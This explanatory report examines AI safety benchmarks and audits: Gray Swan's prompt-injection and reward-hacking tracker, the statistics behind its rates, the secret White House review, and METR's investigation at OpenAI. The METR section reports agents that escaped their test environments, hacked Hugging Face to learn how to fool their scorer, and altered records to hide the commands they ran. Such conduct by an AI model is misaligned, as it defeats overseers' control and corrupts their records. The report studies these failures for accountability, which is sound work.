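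Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI suggests asking what exactly a claim based on a benchmark asserts, what the test measured, and whether the two match. The headline of Whitehead's article on the tracker ends with "Open Models Faring Worst". That matches the results for prompt injection, where open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but not the results for reward hacking. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly on reward hacking, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rates.

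UA.News describes the 94.3% for Nvidia's model as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. That could be the average success rate of an attack, which would mean that nearly every attack worked, or the chance that at least one of the 15 works. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *q*)^15, which reaches 94.3% when *q* is about 17%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% would mean a success rate of about 0.15% per attack. The ranking would be the same under either definition, but a company estimating its own risk would get very different answers.

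### How many runs?

The press reports don't give the number of runs in Gray Swan's test. If, for example, Gray Swan ran each of the 25 scenarios five times, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be one failure in 125 runs. That would be weak evidence about the true rate, because luck could easily have made it zero failures or three.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent runs, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives these limits, with *z* = 1.96:

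(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.008 and *n* = 125, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 4.4%. The table shows the same calculation for the other published rates and for a larger number of runs.

| | Published rate | Interval with 125 runs | Interval with 725 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.4% | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (each) | 4.1% | 1.8% to 9.2% | 2.9% to 5.8% |
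| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 42% to 60% | 47% to 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54% to 71% | 59% to 66% |

With 125 runs, the data would be only weak evidence of a difference between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. If two models were equally prone to cheat and had six failures between them, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The gap between these two models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance under either assumption.

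The published rates suggest that Gray Swan did more than 125 runs. With 125 runs, each failure adds 0.8 percentage points, so a model could score 4.0% or 4.8% but not 4.1%. If the company ran every scenario equally often and simply counted failures, it would need at least 27 runs per scenario to produce a 4.1%. It would need at least 29 per scenario, or 725 in total, to produce all four rates in the table from the same number of runs. But it may have given partial scores, discarded some runs or repeated some scenarios more than others, in which case this reasoning wouldn't work. Gray Swan could settle the question by publishing the number of runs.

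Reports of the launch also disagree about the lowest reward-hacking rate. Some give 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and others give 0.7% for a different model, without explaining the difference. Gray Swan may have updated the table between reports, or someone may have copied a figure wrongly. A dated list of changes on the tracker would show which happened. The difference is trivial, since in 725 runs five failures would round to 0.7% and six to 0.8%.

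More runs reduce the uncertainty less than the table suggests, because runs of the same scenario aren't independent. Suppose a model cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. It scores 4%, about the same as Anthropic's models, however often the rater repeats the scenarios. The evidence about how it would behave in new scenarios of the same kind is still one failure in 25, with an interval from about 0.7% to 20%. Another model could also score 4% by cheating occasionally in every scenario. The difference would matter a great deal to a business whose work resembled the bad scenario, but only results for each scenario would show it.

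FAR.AI, a nonprofit that ranks models by how well their safeguards resist misuse, does state how many attacks it tried. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it made 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a success if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 0.2% for 1,500 attacks.

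But that limit applies only to attacks like the ones FAR.AI tried. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, compared with 231 of the 500 expert-guided ones. A rater that used only random attacks would have reported a much lower failure rate, with a narrow interval around it.

### What Gray Swan discloses and what it sells

A representative of Gray Swan told Fakti.bg that people need evidence about AI systems that they can verify and challenge. The press coverage includes the benchmarks' topics, the number of scenarios or attacks in two of them, and the rates for some models, but no transcripts, run counts, model settings or scoring code. Anyone relying on the tracker would need to look for these on Gray Swan's own site before quoting a rate. The settings matter because a model may behave differently with more time to reason or different tools.

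Gray Swan already produces this kind of record for its customers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers AI developers "reproducible transcripts, severity judgments, and raw attempt data" from private tests by its human experts. Publishing all of that for the tracker would help attackers, but Gray Swan could publish the transcripts of harmless scenarios, including most cases of reward hacking.

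Several of the rated companies are also Gray Swan's customers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. OpenAI's models took the first four places for reward hacking. Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs, and safety training for developers of open-weight models. A ranking in which many models look vulnerable, especially open-weight ones, is good advertising for both products.

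None of this shows that the results are wrong. Google DeepMind and xAI were also customers, yet their models had the two worst reward-hacking rates in the coverage, which simple favouritism would not easily explain. According to UA.News, Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of the conclusions. This addresses the tracker's funding but not the incentive to keep customers, a familiar problem for credit rating agencies.

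A published conflict-of-interest policy would help. Apollo Research, another company that tests models for AI developers, publishes part of its own. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no investments or miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. For the tracker, it would be most useful to know whether Kolter helps test OpenAI's models or choose the benchmarks.

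Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Its models did badly on the two that were widely reported, but these may well be among the other five, because UA.News describes the 12 joint tests as a separate addition. If so, the results don't show whether Nvidia gained anything from helping to write tests. A better check would compare its models' ranks on the 12 joint benchmarks with their ranks on the other five. A much better rank on the joint ones would be suspicious, though it could also mean that Nvidia works harder on the problems it chose to measure.

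A rater can also favour a company by accident. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer describes how Gray Swan tested its model with an automated attacker called Shade. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan trained Shade against Anthropic's Claude models. Shade might therefore find weaknesses in Claude more easily than in other models, which would make Claude look worse than it is. Claude models came close behind Gemini 4 on the tracker's prompt injection benchmark. The coverage doesn't establish whether Gray Swan used Shade there, but if it did, Shade's training could explain the order at the top.

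### Chatbot Arena and the best of ten

The best-known dispute about a test-based ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by general quality, not safety. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

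*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) found that Chatbot Arena's operators let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the final version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

Picking the best score can produce a gain even when the variants are identical. Suppose a company submits ten copies of one model whose true score is 1300. After roughly 500 votes each, chance moves a copy's measured score by about 15 points in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will on average exceed the true score by about 1.54 times those 15 points, so the company gains about 23 points without improving the model. Singh and colleagues also submitted several variants to the real Arena and found that this can give an advantage even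 when the models are identical or nearly identical.

Chance can't easily explain a gain of 100 points, however. Dividing 100 by 1.54 gives a typical spread of 65 points between variants, and voting errors are that large only when each variant has about 30 votes. With more votes, most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. In that case the company has found a version that voters prefer, and it deserves some credit. The operators could separate luck from real preference by discarding the votes used to choose the winner and scoring it on new ones.

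The operators, who later renamed the site LMArena, rejected the accusation of unfairness. They argued that companies that submitted fewer models were not treated unfairly, because any developer could submit more. They also refused to publish scores for unreleased models, because nobody else could use those models to check the scores. They agreed to change how the site chooses models to show voters. Earlier that month, they had tightened their rules after Meta advertised a high rank for Llama 4 that belonged to a special version tuned to give answers voters like.

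Their reply deals with fairness between companies, but readers of the leaderboard also need to know whether a company tried one model or ten to get a score of 1323. The operators could publish the number of private variants beside each score without revealing how any unreleased model performed.

How Chatbot Arena chooses models for comparison matters because developers can use the votes as data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the finding by Singh and colleagues that closed models appear more often and are removed less often, so their developers collect more data from the Arena and can fit their models to it. The paper concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. That may be right, but unequal access to data shows only that some companies can adapt to the voters better than others, not what the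 voters reward.

A safety ranking could have the same problem. Gray Swan sells "comparative scoring across checkpoints", which are successive versions of a model during training. A customer could have ten checkpoints tested and release the one with the lowest failure rate. A responsible company should do this if that checkpoint really is safer, but if it scored best by chance, the published failure rate would be too low. There is no evidence that anyone has gamed the tracker this way. Gray Swan could guard against it by running new tests on the released model and stating which developers had bought similar private tests.

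### Which test items to keep secret

Raters withhold test items mainly to stop developers from training their models on them. Some items would also help criminals if published. These are good reasons to withhold items, but they don't justify withholding the criteria, as the White House does with its testing framework. If a developer knows that a rater will measure reward hacking but doesn't know the tasks, it can prepare only by making its model cheat less.

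Scale AI publishes 500 of the 1,010 or so prompts in Fortress and keeps the rest private. This lets outsiders judge the quality of the prompts, and it lets Scale AI check whether a model was trained on the public ones. If a model's failure rate is about 30%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than six points between the two halves. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. The check works only if the rater splits the prompts at random. Otherwise the public half might be easier or better written.

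The rater can also publish statistics on each hidden item without publishing the item, such as the share of models that failed it, the number of runs, and how often two judges agreed on the verdict. An item that every model passes doesn't help to rank them. If the models that fail an item are mostly ones with good records elsewhere, the item may contain a mistake, and the rater should have someone reread it.

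A rater can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test items to show that it didn't change them after seeing the results. It puts the items in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. This string is the fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the items. The random number stops a developer from guessing an item and checking the guess against the fingerprint. The rater publishes the fingerprint before testing and the file a year or two later, when it retires the items. Anyone can then run the file through the same hash function and check that the fingerprints match.

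The fingerprint should also cover the scoring rule, the list of models and the planned number of runs. Otherwise, a rater could keep the items fixed but drop a model with embarrassing results. The rater should also announce in advance which fingerprint belongs to which edition, so that it cannot publish fingerprints for ten sets of items and later open only the file with the most convenient results. A fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed, so the items in it may still be bad.

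That requires somebody outside to see the items and run them again. Gray Swan already shares data with bodies that could do this. Its *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company gave the full dataset to the British and American government institutes that test AI, and gave each developer the data on its own models. If it also gave the institutes the tracker's hidden items, either one could rerun a random tenth of them and publish its own failure rates beside Gray Swan's. The institute would have to do so fairly soon, before developers update or retire the models.

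## The White House testing framework: unpublished criteria and results

The American institute that could rerun Gray Swan's tests had stopped publishing its own research by November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small division of the Commerce Department. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) had credited it with comparing Chinese and American models "in a public fashion".

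The US government also reviews some AI models before release, under a framework that the White House finished in the summer of 2026. The government has published neither the criteria nor any results. Outsiders can therefore learn less from this review than from SaferAI's scores or even a campaigner's report card, although a government can get access that no nonprofit rater has.

### From the executive order to a finished framework

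President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after rejecting a draft in May. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and some industry officials had wanted 14.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

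The other is a voluntary framework for handling those models. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and give officials up to 30 days of access to it. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early so they can secure things like power grids and hospitals. The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to these partners, so the public may wait longer. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework.

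The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two of its Claude models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the government, so it is one side's version. If it is right, a developer may well not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

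According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but declined to describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

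The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even acknowledge that they took part.

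### The request, the lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit whose stated mission is to keep American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. On August 7 it used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). No agency had produced a record by September 1, when the group sued.

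Two weeks later, the White House science office sent the first records, 132 pages on which officials had blacked out almost everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

That month Protect Democracy also narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions an agreement between the two sides. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did supply an index of them, which Protect Democracy posted online and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

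| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

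The first message on this list about trusted partners predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the rules. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. If the partners are drawn from the labs' customers, an organisation that doesn't already buy from a frontier lab may have little chance of becoming a partner.

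When Protect Democracy asked for the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft that predates the signed order. The government may have no later document that sets out the legal basis, or its search may have missed one.

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that exemption protects only classified information and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or only a few passages may be classified. In the letter, officials claim that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and that they can't separate out any part for release. A judge could test both claims by reading the seven pages in private. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling in the documents it reviewed.

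The Act's exemptions don't apply to Congress, so it has another way to get the framework. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the incoming committee chairs have promised a great deal of AI oversight. A committee could subpoena the seven-page framework in January.

### What is public and what is not

| | Public | Not public |
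|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The NSA director decides, using a threshold for hacking ability | The threshold, and which models exceeded it |
| Tests | They measure "advanced cyber capabilities" | The tasks, the number of runs, the scoring, and whether reviewers test anything else |
| Pass standard | The order sets none | Whether the framework has one |
| Reviewers | The agencies and offices involved | Who runs the tests, and their qualifications |
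| Early access | The government first, then trusted partners | The partners' names and how officials choose them |
| Results | Altman's remark about Astra | The findings on Astra or any other model |

The first row reflects a policy choice that other governments have made differently. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. Protect Democracy's case page describes the framework as covering only models whose developers don't release their code (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). If so, the review leaves out the open-weight models that did worst on Gray Swan's prompt injection tests.

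Trump's order mentions only cyber capabilities, so the tests are also narrower than the phrase "AI safety testing" suggests. A model could do well on them and still help an amateur make a pathogen or encourage a teenager to harm himself. The White House didn't claim otherwise, and said in a statement quoted by PBS that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

It isn't clear that a model can pass. The NSA director designates a model as covered when he finds that it is very good at hacking, which is neither a pass nor a fail. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, announces that its new model "passed White House testing". That could mean that the model was too weak to count as covered, that the reviewers tried Larkfield's safeguards and found them strong, or that the reviewers had the model for 30 days and nobody objected. A customer deciding whether to trust Larkfield would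 want to know which.

Publishing the framework might not settle this. Seven pages are enough for procedures but hardly for a full set of tests, which are presumably in the classified benchmarking documents. Protect Democracy told the court that it isn't asking for those benchmarks or thresholds. Even if it gets everything it requested, outsiders will know the rules of the review but won't be able to repeat a review themselves.

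### What a pass would tell an outsider

Suppose the review does end in a pass or a fail, and that 20% of the submitted models have a serious flaw, such as safeguards that any competent criminal can get around. Suppose also that 95% of the sound models pass. How much a pass should reassure anyone then depends on *c*, the share of flawed models that the test catches:

Chance of a flaw after a pass = 0.2(1 − *c*) / (0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.8 × 0.95)

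| Share of flawed models caught | Share of all models that pass | Chance that a passed model has a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 86% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 92% | 17.4% |

Before the review, the chance of a flaw was 20%. A pass on the best of these tests cuts it to about 2.5%, while a pass on the worst barely changes it. The announcement would be the same either way, so a reader who doesn't know the method can't tell which row applies.

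Publishing the pass rate alone wouldn't show how likely a passed model is to have a flaw. A rate of 92% could come from the weak test in the last row, or from the strong test if only about 3.5% of the submitted models were flawed. The chance that a passed model had a flaw would be 17% with the weak test and about 0.4% with the strong one.

The government could publish a much more useful figure, the share of serious flaws its testers catch, without revealing any test items. To measure it, staff could plant serious flaws in copies of some models and mix these copies with ordinary ones, without telling the testers which were which. If the testers caught 18 of 20, the true catch rate would probably lie between 70% and 97%. With the other figures unchanged, a model that passed would then have between a 1% and 7% chance of having a flaw. The planted flaws would have to resemble those developers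 introduce by accident, or the test would look better than it is.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to Astra yet because there is no reported verdict. Altman could have called the process "productive" whether the reviewers found nothing or found something alarming that OpenAI then fixed. Astra's release also doesn't show that it passed, since the order doesn't let the reviewers block a release.

### Which parts the reasons for secrecy cover

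The White House has said little in public to defend its secrecy. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, it argues that some aspects of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. There are better arguments, but each applies to only part of what the government withholds.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test items. A realistic hacking task might include an unfixed software flaw or a working method of attack, and publishing the task would make these available to criminals. Secrecy also stops developers from training on the items, as it does for private benchmarks. The security argument applies fairly well to the threshold too. A foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold and which models had exceeded it would learn roughly how well American models can hack. A developer that knew the threshold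 might also tune its model to score just below it.

But it's hard to see how an attacker could use a description of who conducts the review, how long each stage takes, or what a developer can do if it thinks the result is wrong.

There is a decent reason to withhold the names of the trusted partners, at least for a while. A list of the hospitals and utilities with early access would show an attacker which ones didn't have it, and would show a thief where an unreleased model might be stolen. There is much less reason to withhold the selection criteria or the number of partners in each industry.

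Trade secrets justify confidentiality about the model itself. OpenAI would be foolish to hand over Astra a month early if its competitors could then read about its abilities. This reason is much weaker once the model is on sale. A more lasting reason is that participation is voluntary. A developer that expects a public failing grade may stay away, and the government might then never learn about the model's flaws. That is a good argument for keeping individual results confidential, but it doesn't cover the criteria, which the participating companies already know.

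The third argument is that the science is too immature. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods measure only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. If the government published a poor test, companies might treat it as the official standard for years. A version number and an expiry date would reduce that danger. An immature test is also more likely to contain mistakes, so its makers have more to gain from letting outsiders look for them. SaferAI's argument from the history of nuclear power supports the same conclusion.

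Claiming that it is internal advice is the weakest ground for withholding the finished framework. Officials need to be able to argue frankly over a draft, which is a reason to protect the May draft. But they took companies through the framework in August, and if those companies saw the July 31 document, it is hard to call it advice within the government.

Many of the critics accept some of the arguments for secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump on September 9. The signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. In their letter (ARI (2026)), they grant that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Apart from the exact threshold, the arguments for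 secrecy cover little of what they request.

### What the secrecy costs

The most basic objection is that outsiders can't catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is flawed, all of his decisions will share the flaw, and the people best placed to notice it are employed by the agencies that wrote the standard.

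Protect Democracy gives the example of the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, so other researchers could start working on the problem. But those researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for a model escaping its test environment, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume it has filled.

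Another worry is favouritism. A bank with early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws can repair its own systems weeks before a rival bank can. On its case page, Protect Democracy accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before, and the group argues that secrecy would let officials favour their friends. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen any trusted partner for a bad reason, but the secrecy also prevents them from showing that they chose fairly. Published selection criteria would help, and so would an independent official who checked the confidential list against them.

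The large labs also have an advantage because they know the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly helped to edit them, while a smaller developer can't prepare for a review whose requirements it hasn't seen. ARI and its co-signers warn that this could entrench the largest labs' models. This unfairness alone doesn't justify full publication, because the government could remove most of it without informing the public, by giving the framework to any developer that asked for it and signed a confidentiality agreement.

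### What a secret review can still do

Suppose federal reviewers find that Larkfield's new model will break into a company's network if the user claims to be its security officer. They tell Larkfield, which delays the launch for two weeks and fixes the problem. The reviewers also warn the trusted partners about the weaknesses that the model exploited. The review makes people safer even though nobody outside the process knows about it. OpenAI may have had a similar experience with Astra, which would explain why Altman called the process productive.

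Now suppose Larkfield launches the model unchanged after the review. The order gives the reviewers no power to stop the launch, and the confidentiality rules may keep them from warning customers. In both cases, the public sees only a new model on sale until something goes wrong.

Public accountability requires that outsiders can see the rule and the reviewers' findings, and can object if the decision doesn't fit them. Federal car safety tests work this way. The Associated Press describes how government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public. If the tests were private, a carmaker might still strengthen a weak door, but buyers couldn't avoid cars whose makers hadn't fixed such faults, and independent engineers couldn't argue that the test used the wrong speed.

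Some of this is possible even for classified tests, if the person who checks them has a security clearance and doesn't report to the people who run them. Recent changes at CAISSI seem to go the other way. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that its findings could now be softened to please the industry. Others think a closer tie could bring it more attention and money, which it could use, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. (The accord on outside auditors that AI companies signed at the White House in September is a separate arrangement.)

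An inspector general, the internal watchdog at most federal agencies, would be better placed to check. With a security clearance and a few technical staff, they could rerun a sample of the tests and publish how often the results matched the original ones, without naming any models or disclosing any test items.

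## Auditors with inside access: what they can see and what they may publish

A government inspector general can demand the government's files. Nobody has a comparable right inside an AI company, so an outside auditor usually has to negotiate. The company gives the auditor access to its logs, unreleased models and staff, and in return the auditor accepts limits on what it may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites security and commercial secrets as the reasons for the limits, much as in the federal review. How much of what the auditor learns becomes public depends on the terms, which varied a great deal in 2026.

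### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, and a day later it had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this one. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI didn't pay METR but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

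The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI had added one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, so METR didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would help. A customer would probably most like to know these things. According to The Decoder, METR's July proposal had included root causes and planned fixes, and METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, although its agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

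OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI then invited the team back twice. By the third visit, METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. It also couldn't pull data from OpenAI's systems itself.

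METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, even though they knew the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had altered the record to show a different command from the one it ran.

METR disclosed that it had left most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied or that some of the tampering was too subtle to notice.

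OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than a hundred in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased some others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR's one protection was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote that OpenAI had not, except for redactions marked in the text. One of those redactions removed context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

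METR says in a footnote that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't treat the report's wording as entirely METR's own.

### What a reader can check in METR's report

Anyone can see METR's questions, its terms and its stated limits, and can redo some of the arithmetic. For example, METR found clear signs of tampering in 96 transcripts, which is indeed about 7% of 1,300. Readers can also compare parts of its timeline with the one Hugging Face published, such as the date Hugging Face cut the agents off.

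Only someone with the transcripts could explain some of the other figures. In the largest set, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR estimates that Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Both figures could be right, because the set includes agents that used the message board without joining the attack, and Sol's agents may have been less likely to join than others. That would be an interesting finding about a model that the public can use.

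METR tested whether OpenAI had given it enough data. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in its transcripts for the action that sent each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The method is sound, but a sample of 100 is too small to support a much stronger claim. Even if METR had traced every message in the sample, up to about 3% of the activity could still have come from agents missing from its transcripts, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 messages that weren't files.

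Letting auditors publish what they didn't see also seems to have improved the evidence. METR noted in its second draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with a third visit and a much larger set of transcripts. Companies have a reason to show auditors more when they know the auditors will disclose any gaps.

### Four levels of assurance

METR describes its report's limits in its own terms, so a reader can't easily compare the report with another auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state which of their four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) it reached.

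| | Time and access | What the auditor could then say | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months. Use of several versions of a model, a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
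| AAL-2 | Months. Partial access to model internals, training logs, decision records, interviews | We repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its rule for this release | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years. Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
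| AAL-4 | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. At AAL-3, they also require the funding to come from someone other than the audited company.

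SaferAI sees nothing private and tests no models, so its ratings fall short of the first level, AAL-1. They justify statements like "on this date, the framework contained these commitments", which readers can check for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's index goes a little further by including a survey, though the answers are unverified. An AAL-1 auditor has at least run its own tests on the model.

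METR's work at OpenAI doesn't match any one level of the scale. The transcripts and interviews are the kind of evidence Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, but six days is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and OpenAI assembled the data. METR also investigated only one incident, so its work provides little evidence about the company as a whole. The free computing alone was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, which suggests their estimates may be too low for incidents this large.

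The paper has more than forty authors, and several work for organisations that sell or perform this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if audits became standard. That is a reason to scrutinise the claim that companies need more auditing, but the scale mostly gives readers grounds to trust low-level audits less, which isn't in an auditor's commercial interest.

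### Who hires the auditor, and what the public gets

In 2026 two states passed laws on AI audits, two developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies signed an accord at the White House.

| | Who chooses and pays | Standard | What the public gets | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | A summary and a redacted report | First audits due from 2028 |
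| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | State requirements for assessors | A state registry of auditors | Signed, and SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic chooses, and METR's policy is to take no payment | No common standard | METR's assessments, with narrow redactions | METR started in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI chooses, and METR's policy is the same | A scope agreed with each evaluator | Some findings, with redactions | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
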